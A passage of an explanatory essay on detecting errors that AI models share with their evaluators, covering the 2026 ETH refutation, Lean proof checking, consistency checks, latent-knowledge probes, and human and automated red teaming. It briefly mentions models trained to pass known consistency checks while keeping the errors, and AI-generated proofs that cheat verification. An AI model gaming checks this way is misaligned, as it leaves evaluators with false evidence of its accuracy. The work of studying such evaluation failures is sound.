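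1. In the second rule, replace switch 2 with a blend of switches 2 and 3, in which switch 2 has weight 1 − T and switch 3 has weight T. Setting T to 0 gives back the original puzzle.
2. With the blend in place, the counting formula gives 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3. The puzzle now splits into two independent parts with 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3.
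4. The slope of the line at that point is −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore raises the count from 3 to 5, which is the right answer.

In a large puzzle the line becomes a complicated curve, and the hard part of the proof is limiting the computation needed to find its slopes. OpenAI reached its best bound by a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Direct computation would not have exposed this error. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm with the best bound tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules. No computer could store a puzzle of that size. Engineers could have run 3-SAT programs for another thousand years without seeing anything that contradicted ETH, so their experience was never good evidence for it. The algorithm is a counterexample to ETH in the sense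 that ETH rules out any such algorithm, but unlike Alpöge's function, it cannot be tested by putting in numbers. Only a proof can show that it always works and always meets its time limit.

### What a Lean proof does and does not check

OpenAI published its refutation with a Lean proof. Such proofs used to be so laborious that hardly anyone wrote them. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) says the work was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. A model took 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument for another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

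Lean establishes that a formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. It can't establish that the statement means what people think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* keeps these two questions apart and describes increasingly strict checks on the first:

- Tick marks in the editor show that Lean's core program, the kernel, has accepted the proof, given everything it imports.
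- A command lists the axioms behind the proof. Three are standard. Any other may be a gap or an added assumption.
- A separate tool replays the stored proof through the kernel, to catch bugs and some kinds of cheating.
- For the strictest check, a reviewer writes the intended statement in a trusted file. Another tool builds the submitted proof in isolation and confirms that it proves that exact statement.

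The manual advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. Even the strictest check relies on Lean's logic and kernel, and on a person having written the right statement.

Formal checking is most likely to go wrong at the last requirement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it. If the community has not already checked a theorem's formal statement, it asks for a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the theorem. Leech and colleagues report that, as of 10 October, nobody had done this for the formal statements in the release of 372 results. The risk varies a good deal, and they point out that one major theorem in the release, about the zeta function, has a nine-line statement built on a standard definition, which leaves little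 room for a trick.

Statements about running time are easier to formalize incorrectly, because someone has to define the machine, its steps and the way it reads a puzzle. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, another of Fortnow's posts, calls computational complexity "very messy to formulate technically". Suppose a formal version of the refutation measured the puzzle's size in bits instead of switches. Naming n different switches takes roughly n log n bits, so even trying all 2^n settings would count as subexponential in the number of bits. Lean would accept a proof of this true statement, but the statement would have no bearing on ETH.

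Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, but with a slightly weaker time bound. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the exponent in the Lean version contains the square of log log n, where the paper has only log log n. Either bound refutes ETH.

Shorter proofs are another safeguard, because people can read them without relying on the Lean definitions. Two researchers posted simplified versions within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

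Understanding the original is taking longer than checking it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" and leaves outside experts to digest them. For ETH, the experts are Ryan Williams of MIT and the two researchers who proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi. According to 许 (2026), *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report for *China Science Daily*, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable. The group planned an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and another in person in 2027. Someone judging a candidate can accept the verdict now, but an explanation of where everyone went wrong may take another year.

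### What happened to the results that relied on ETH

A theorem of the form "if ETH is true, this problem takes exponential time" is still correct, but it no longer gives a reason to believe that the problem takes exponential time.

The second half is now known to be false in some cases, such as Independent Set, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network with no direct links between them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the new 3-SAT algorithms carry over to this problem and many similar ones. They don't obviously carry over when the chosen points must also form a connected group, because describing the connections in 3-SAT takes too many extra switches. The Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, a separate assumption about satisfying as many rules as possible, has also been refuted. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential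 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that either refutation of ETH also refutes this hypothesis, although neither of the papers refuting ETH mentions this.

Other claims have lost their support without being refuted. One example concerns the problem of searching a large collection of long lists of zeros and ones for two that never have a 1 in the same position. SETH implied that no method is much faster than comparing every pair. Such claims may still be true, as Computational Complexity stresses, because the failure of SETH doesn't supply a faster method.

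Many results still hold in a weaker form under a weaker assumption. Brunner and colleagues propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent is n^0.99, or any other fixed power below one of the input size n. The new algorithms are not that fast. For puzzles whose rules and switches can be drawn on a flat map without crossing lines, ETH had ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out n^0.49, or any other fixed power below one half. The loss is small, but this hypothesis is also unproved.

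The most instructive case is Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. Cao and Chen conjectured that an algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k. Others soon proved that this was impossible unless ETH was false, and for more than a decade the best algorithm took about 1.62^k steps. In November 2026, *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (Firbas and Sorge, 2026) proved Cao and Chen right. Disproving ETH did not settle the conjecture by itself, because the obvious translation into 3-SAT uses about k log k switches, so Firbas and Sorge first had to find a way to break the problem into simpler cases.

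### Whether these were shared errors

A false claim is a clear case of shared error only if both evaluators and models accept it as fact. The Jacobian conjecture was open, so an answer key that listed it as unproved was correct until July 2026. ETH was a working assumption. Careful authors wrote "assuming ETH" in their theorems, and at least one specialist had published odds that gave it a substantial chance of being false.

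Cluster Editing shows how an assumption can come to be treated as fact. Suppose an examiner had read the theorem and written the question "Does Cluster Editing have a subexponential algorithm in k?", with "no" as the accepted answer. By dropping the words "unless ETH fails", the examiner would have turned a correct theorem into an error in the answer key. A model that answered "no" would have shared the error and been marked correct. Auditors can look for dropped conditions like this one by comparing the key with the original theorem, long before anyone knows which assumptions are false.

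It is unclear whether any model held these beliefs, because Smithsonian Magazine, Cook and Computational Complexity do not report what models had answered about either claim before it was overturned. The two cases show that independent evidence can overturn an idea that experts had used or studied for decades, but they are not documented shared errors. A researcher could test for this by disabling web search on models whose training ended before July 2026 and recording whether they assert each claim, assume it or call it unproved.

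### Claims that no check can settle

An obvious objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, while many of the beliefs that matter most are not mathematical. No proof will show whether eating meat is wrong, and no experiment is likely to settle how minimum wages affect employment in general. If evaluators and models share a mistaken view on such a question, there may be no way to find out.

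The objection is right that an evaluator should not invent a verdict, but the evaluator can still grade the model's confidence. On the kindergarten question from TruthfulQA, a model could earn the mark by reporting that the research conflicts and describing the evidence on each side, and lose it by presenting either answer as settled. This would have worked for ETH as well. Before October 2026, the best reply to "Does 3-SAT take exponential time?" was that most researchers assumed so but nobody had proved it. An evaluator who rewarded that reply would not have had to change the mark later.

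A model could do well on a test of open questions by calling every question open, so the test should also include settled ones. If 100 questions are settled and 50 are open, that model scores 50 out of 150.

Evaluators still have to decide which questions are open, and they can share a mistake about that too. One precaution is to record what kind of evidence supports each accepted answer. An item can count as settled if somebody can name the proof, measurement or document that supports it. If the only support is that specialists agree, the evaluator should treat it as open until someone finds more evidence, as this rule would have required for ETH from the start.

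Evaluators can often check parts of a contested claim even when they can't check the whole. A dispute about minimum wages, for example, may involve a prediction that restaurant employment in a particular city will fall in the year after a rise. Evaluators can check that prediction against the city's employment figures, though the figures won't show what caused any change. A moral argument usually has factual premises, such as what an animal can feel, and evaluators can ask for evidence on those without grading the moral conclusion.

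## Searching for contradictions when no answer is known

Independent evidence can settle a claim only after someone has chosen to check it. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the 40 shared errors look just like the 855 true answers. A consistency check is one way to tell some of them apart. It tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, so it needs no answer key and works even where the model and the evaluators agree.

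*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed the method for models that are better than people at a task. Nobody can mark such a model's individual answers, but people often know how the answers must be related. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

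In general, write x₁, …, xₙ for the questions and f(x) for the model's answer to question x. The evaluator chooses a relation R between questions and a relation S between answers, such that whenever R holds for the questions, S must hold for their true answers. In the World Cup example, R is "the first event cannot happen without the second", and S is "the first probability is no higher than the second". The model is consistent if, for all questions,

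R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ S(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

The evaluator then looks for questions that satisfy R but whose answers break S. The true answers would satisfy S, so at least one of the model's answers is false. If all the conflicting answers match the answer key, the key contradicts itself, and at least one of those answers is a shared error. Most benchmarks are lists of unrelated questions, though, so the evaluator usually has to write the follow-up questions. These have no answer key, and the false answer may be to one of them.

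### A contradiction with three possible repairs

Suppose a model is forecasting a football cup. A is the event that a certain team reaches the final, and B is the event that it wins the final. The model gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B given A) = 0.5, and P(A and B) = 0.45 for winning the cup. But probabilities must satisfy

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The three answers cannot all be right. If the model had to accept bets at its own odds, a bettor could make money from it without knowing any football. The bettor sells the model a ticket for $0.45 that pays $1 if the team wins the cup. The bettor then buys two tickets from the model. The first costs $0.50, pays $1 if the team wins the final, and refunds the price if the team never gets there. The second costs $0.30 and pays $0.50 if the team reaches the final.

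| Outcome | Cup ticket sold | Final ticket bought | Half-ticket bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the cup | −$0.55 | +$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.15 |
| Loses the final | +$0.45 | −$0.50 | +$0.20 | $0.15 |
| Misses the final | +$0.45 | $0 | −$0.30 | $0.15 |

The guaranteed profit proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Lowering the chance of winning the cup to 0.30 would restore consistency, but so would raising P(B given A) to 0.75 or P(A) to 0.90. All three answers could also be too high, as they would be if the true values were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.16. Deciding which answers to change takes evidence about the team. A model that answered 0.6, 0.5 and 0.30 would have passed the check even if those answers were inaccurate.

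### Early tests on chess, forecasts and legal decisions

Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any person, so people can't reliably judge its rating of a single position. But even a beginner can see that rotating a board without pawns doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. When Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected 200,000 random pawnless positions, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of them, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, but put Black's chance at 0% once that move was made.

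Strengthening the engine with eight times as much search made these failures only 3 to 6.6 times less frequent. A program that evolved awkward positions found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random questions may partly reflect a weak search for failures.

For forecasting, Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on four rules. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

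| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A model can give different answers to the same question, but when the researchers asked identical questions four times, this randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations of the rewording rule. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering. Its strong violations of the first rule fell to 2.9%, but those of the rewording rule rose to 17.3%, and it did no better on Bayes' rule. A developer who trains a model to pass a known list of checks may therefore remove the inconsistencies that reveal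 errors without correcting the errors themselves.

The legal tests used bail decisions and human rights cases. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused a suspect bail but granted it when the same suspect had a worse record. A smaller model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

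### Whether inconsistent models are less accurate

These models are long obsolete, but researchers have since studied whether models that contradict themselves more are also wrong more often. The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

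In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten consistency rules. They measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, as in the cup example, and compared it with the Brier score. Violations of the cup rule had a correlation of 0.92 with worse Brier scores on questions from forecasting websites, and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. The rule about opposites was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, which makes sense because a model that always answers 50% never breaks it. The study included only a few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues note that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

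In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 models that forecast share prices. They asked each question in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The guaranteed profit from betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts ranged from about 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. The models' rankings by consistency and accuracy were nearly the same (correlation 0.91), although their Brier scores differed little. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model ten times less consistent, so some contradictions come from the wording of the question and not from a false belief. An evaluator should reword and repeat the questions before treating a contradiction as a candidate error.

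These correlations are less useful for finding shared errors than they look, because they help identify the worse forecaster but not which of its claims are false. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events correctly. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that a forecaster built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search still gave contradictory probabilities for such events. Moving its probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. They also trained a small model to revise the probabilities using the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions. This improved the Brier score by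 9.3% and removed 82–90% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the small model improved the score by only 2.7%.

The model's reasoning helps because it may contain evidence about which answer to change. In the cup example, it might show that the model took 0.45 from a bookmaker and guessed 0.5. An evaluator who finds a contradiction should therefore collect the model's reasoning for each answer, which also gives the adjudicator somewhere to start.

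### Contrast-consistent search

If evaluators could detect what a model represents as true, regardless of what it answers, each disagreement with the answer key would mark a possible error in the key. They can't train a detector on the key, because it would learn the key's errors too, so researchers have tried to build one from consistency alone.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which works as follows:

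1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true.
2. Run both through the model and record its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it reads.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself is no longer the main difference.
4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p₊ and p₋.

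The fitting process makes this quantity as small as possible, averaged over the questions:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises assigning both a probability near 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. This suggests that the model still represented correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from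 the unusual prompt rather than the wrong answers in it.

The main objection is that many things besides truth are consistent in this sense. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can get a perfect score. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, whether h stands for "the answer is yes" or "the question mentions a banana".

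Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was favourable. In another test, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. The researchers expect more elaborate consistency rules to have the same problem. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text on the internet, and those beliefs can be consistent too. The beliefs of people who write answer keys would be another example.

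### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a set of statements true or false and looks for the labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides each label in turn and checks how confidently the model predicts it from all the others. Peer prediction applies a related idea to several models, scoring each by how much its answers help to predict the others'. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty for contradictions. Without that penalty, labelling everything "true" could score well. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and labels one statement at a time, repairing contradictions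 as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model on its own labels. On TruthfulQA, the trained model was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% after training on the answer key and 63.0% for contrast-consistent search. In another test, the model judged which of two blog posts a man had written. It was about 80% accurate whether it was trained on its own labels or on correct ones, while human annotators were 60% accurate. This is the best evidence that such methods can recover something the evaluators don't know, because the correct answers came from the bloggers' own reports, not the annotators' guesses.

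The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence, because repeating an error in the key would have raised the score. The method may also have scored higher because it used information from the key. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, point out that the consistency rule used the key to determine which answers to a question had to share a label. If five answers are all false and one is obviously so, the rule requires the other four to be labeled false too. They also had trouble reproducing the method, whose labels on one dataset reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%. On two of the benchmarks, much simpler methods performed nearly as well as training on correct labels.

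The main objection is that the method may not find the truth when another pattern is more prominent. Wen and colleagues themselves showed a simple case in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests on contrast-consistent search and on a method related to Wen's that takes less compute. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether politicians' statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Their confidence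 was also about as high for political values as for arithmetic. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has correct labels to check against.

In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used coherence to recover the values of different personas and matched the results of training on correct labels for each persona. So one model can yield several coherent sets of answers, and coherence alone can't determine which is true.

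Defenders can reply that the model's training favours the true set. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that this kind of self-improvement works when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. This is reassuring about mistakes that are rare in the training text, but a model that closely approximates that process will also reproduce imitative falsehoods.

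### Which shared errors leave a contradiction

An evaluator can detect a false belief through contradiction only if the model also accepts a conflicting claim and the evaluator knows a rule connecting the two. For example, before October 2026, a model might have answered that mathematicians had proved that Cluster Editing has no subexponential algorithm. Separate questions could have established that every known proof assumed ETH and that nobody had proved ETH. Those three answers cannot all be true, so the contradiction would have shown that the first answer left out the condition that ETH is true, even though ETH had not yet been refuted.

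Whether a search for contradictions finds the error in the ampule question depends on what else the model has learned. If the model accepts the one-hour limit but can also report that the United States Pharmacopeia requires immediate use, two questions will reveal the conflict. If it has learned only the misleading slide, its answers will be consistent.

Sometimes the evidence that would conflict with an error does not exist yet. In 1980, the usual explanation of stomach ulcers fitted everything else that doctors knew. Later trials showed that antibiotics could cure ulcers, which that explanation did not account for. Even then, the conflict was not a strict contradiction, because a disease can have several causes. Fluri and colleagues mainly used rules that always hold, which avoids false alarms but misses looser conflicts like this one.

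In mathematics, a false belief always conflicts with some true statement, but finding the conflict may be as hard as discovering that the belief is false. A model that accepted the Jacobian conjecture could have calculated correctly that Alpöge's function sends two different points to the same place. To expose the contradiction, an evaluator would have had to ask about that function and those points, and nobody knew to do so until July 2026.

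An isolated falsehood may produce no contradictions. If every reference work gives the wrong birth year for a minor poet, and nothing else is known about the poet's early life, rewording the question will produce the same year. A set of errors that support one another is equally hard to detect, because the answers to follow-up questions within the set will be consistent.

The most promising follow-up questions therefore concern facts that other people established by other means. For instance, a widely repeated figure for deaths from a disease should match the number of cases multiplied by the share of patients who die. If hospitals counted the cases and a separate study measured the death rate, an error in the repeated figure may show up, but if one report supplied all three numbers, they will probably agree whether or not they are true. The same applies to checking published text, such as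 searching for contradictions between Wikipedia articles.

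## Searching with human adversaries and automated red teaming

Another way to find candidates is to reward somebody for finding a model's mistakes. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or models, for inputs on which a system fails. It is good at finding cases where a model is confident and wrong. It has trouble with shared errors, where the evaluators are wrong too, because an evaluator usually decides whether the red team has found a mistake.

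### Paying people for a model's confident mistakes

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied software that identified web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers could avoid them. Such pages made up less than 0.1% of the web. If the software classifies 95% of each kind of page correctly, an inspector who reads 20,000 random pages will see about 20 hateful ones, of which the software will have passed about one as harmless. The inspector will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that the software wrongly flagged. The usual shortcut, inspecting the pages that the software classifies with the least confidence, misses those it classifies wrongly with high confidence.

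The researchers instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to submit pages that the software would misjudge. They needed several attempts to get the payment rule right. At first, workers had to wait up to a few hours for human judges to rule on each page, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the researchers added instant feedback from the software, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the software was wrong.

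The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of mistake. A worker earned one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for a page that the software got wrong. The bonus was highest when the software was almost 100% confident, and proportionally smaller at, say, 75%. Workers also earned a small bonus for a page that the software got right with only 60% confidence. They received provisional points at once, which turned into money when trusted judges confirmed the mistake.

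Of the pages submitted as hate speech cases, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% in a random sample spread evenly across the software's confidence levels. For a second program, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The software had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found. Inspectors could have beaten these error rates by reading only low-confidence pages, but they would have missed the errors made with high confidence. The researchers also showed that a new classifier could learn to recognise the errors workers found, so the software's failures were systematic and not just isolated cases.

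This design works if the judges can recognise a mistake. Attenberg and colleagues assumed that nobody would dispute the truth once it was known, a reasonable assumption for most hate speech. But suppose a page uses a coded insult that neither the software nor the judges recognise. A worker who understands the insult will submit the page, earn no bonus, and learn not to submit similar pages.

### Searching where mistakes cluster

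If confident mistakes form clusters, finding one gives the searcher a reason to look nearby. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) built an algorithm on this idea in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. In one of their tests, a model learned to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which every dog was black and no cat was. It could classify all of those photographs correctly by colour alone, and would then confidently call a white dog a cat.

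The algorithm starts with everything that the model confidently labelled "cat". It can ask an "oracle", meaning some source of true labels, about a limited number of these items. It works in two phases:

1. It sorts the items into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and attaches a short description to each group.
2. It draws one item from each group and asks the oracle about it. After that, it always draws from the group with the highest value of *average reward + √(2 ln N / n)*, where n is the number of draws from that group and N is the number of draws from all groups.

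An item earns a reward of 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, minus a charge for the cost of checking. The average reward favours groups that have already produced errors (exploiting), while the square root favours groups that the search has rarely sampled (exploring). Here is a made-up example after 22 draws. It ignores costs and the algorithm's correction for groups running out of items.

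| Group | Draws | Errors | Average reward | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

The next draw comes from C, even though C has produced no errors. If three more draws from C yield no errors, C's total drops to 1.13, below A's 1.20, and the search goes back to A.

On the photographs, the algorithm drew repeatedly from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely from white cats, which the model had seen in training. It wasted fewer draws than random sampling, a search of the model's least certain answers, or a search of the photographs that least resembled the training set.

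Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that the method does no better than blind search unless the available features distinguish the clusters. For factual claims, the claim's origin would probably be a useful feature. Someone who had confirmed the ampule error could then check the other claims in the same slides.

The oracle is harder to supply. Most people can label a photograph of a dog, but the true label of a disputed claim is what the investigator is trying to find out. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest using crowd workers as the oracle and collecting several labels per item to deal with noise. Repeated labels can correct one worker's mistake, but not a false belief that all the workers share.

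### Bounties for errors in published science

Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays people who report errors in highly cited papers, mostly in psychology. One of its founders, Ruben Arslan, had already tried an anonymous form for reporting mistakes in his own work, without offering payment. He recalls in *Bug Bounty Program* that it brought in a single submission.

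Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, published in August 2024, gives the rates:

| Who | For what | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking one paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Errors found, by severity | Up to 2,500 more |
| Author | Answering questions and sharing data | 250 |
| Author | A review that finds only minor errors or none | 250 more |

The ERROR programme pays reviewers about $285 even if they find no errors, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*. The University of Bern's *ERROR* explains that the programme, not the reviewer, decides how severe each error is, which determines the bonus. The budget is 250,000 francs over four years for about 100 reviews, or about 2,500 francs per review including all costs, so the programme can't afford to pay the top bonus often.

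The reviewers look for mistakes in the code, mismatches between the code and the text, conclusions that the statistics don't support, and wrong citations. Malte Elson, who leads the programme, likes to cite a 2010 paper on national debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later, a doctoral student tried to reproduce it for a class and found that a key spreadsheet calculation left out five of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

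The first ERROR review covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel, which included a survey of how other laboratories had designed a common experiment. The reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, checked 10% of the surveyed papers and found several wrongly copied values, some missing papers and a coding mistake in a figure. None of these errors changed the results. Wessel then had his trainees recheck every paper in the survey, and The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that they found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere and never caught it. The task was simple copying, with no shared false belief involved, and people who had learned the same wrong fact would make the same error far more often.

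In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced a major error in a 2018 paper that linked police killings to regional racial bias. The error affected a core conclusion, and the programme recommended a correction. One researcher, whose post the programme shared, thought it sounded like the common mistake of dividing the outcome by population to control for population. If so, many other reviewers would have made the same mistake and passed the paper.

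By July 2025, the programme had published four full reviews, one of which found a major error, according to *The ERROR project*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University. Four papers are too few to estimate an error rate. The sample also isn't random, because a paper is reviewed only if its authors agree, and authors who fear what a review might find can ignore the request. As of August 2024, authors had agreed for only 17 of the 134 selected papers.

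The programme's strength is that its reviewers work from data and code. Even a reviewer who believes a paper's conclusion can see that a spreadsheet has left out five countries. But the procedure does not test an assumption that a whole field shares unless the reviewer happens to doubt it.

### One automated search, step by step

Human adversaries are slow and expensive, and language models can now do much of their work. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people and GPT-3.5 each study the confident mistakes of smaller models, guess what the mistakes had in common, and write training examples to correct them. GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident mistakes by 22.4%. The human examples reduced them by 15.8% and cost more than ten times as much. People still did better on some tasks that were familiar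 to them.

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to run the whole search. GPT-4 proposed topics such as "important events in World War II", retrieved Wikipedia articles about them, and wrote questions with answers. The tested model had to answer without seeing the articles. GPT-4 then received a list of the topics tried so far, with the tested model's accuracy on each, and proposed harder ones. The search kept only topics that met a test of importance, such as a minimum number of page views. The resulting questions produced 22% more errors than existing benchmarks. They showed, for example, that Google's Gemini Pro, which was strong on ordinary history tests, knew little about Fordism.

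Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, replaced the proposed topics with a search through 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia. They call the method stochastic error ascent. One round goes like this:

1. **Propose.** The program takes 40 paragraphs, which it picks at random in the first round. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads each paragraph and writes multiple-choice questions and their accepted answers. It also rewords the questions, so that an unlucky phrasing doesn't count as ignorance.
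2. **Query.** The tested model answers the questions without seeing the paragraph.
3. **Judge.** The program compares each answer with GPT-4o's. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's 25 questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error".
4. **Move.** The program looks for paragraphs that are close in meaning to the source errors. To save time, it compares article summaries first and then the paragraphs inside the best matches. It draws the next 40 from the results.
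5. **Prune.** The program records which source error led to which new paragraphs. If the paragraphs that follow from a source error turn out to be easy, it drops that source error and stops searching around it.

The rounds continue until the budget runs out. In one comparison the budget was 20,000 queries to the tested model, enough for 20 rounds of 1,000 questions.

Across eight models, the search found an average error rate of 38%, compared with 30% for an equal number of AutoBencher questions. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% against 26%. Each error cost about a ninth as much to find as with AutoBencher. These models are old, so the error rates are out of date, but the same search can run on any model.

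Song and colleagues also compared their search, stochastic error ascent, with Automated Capability Discovery, a 2025 method in which a model invents tasks from its own knowledge. On the same budget, stochastic error ascent found 40.7 times as many errors, at 1/599 of the cost per error. These ratios somewhat overstate its advantage, because the comparison counts high-error paragraphs for stochastic error ascent but failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery. The direction of the result is still plausible, since a model that writes questions from memory will mostly cover material that other models have also learned. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored over 97% on an earlier benchmark whose questions came from a model's memory, and only about 60% on AutoBencher's.

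### Why the loop avoids shared errors

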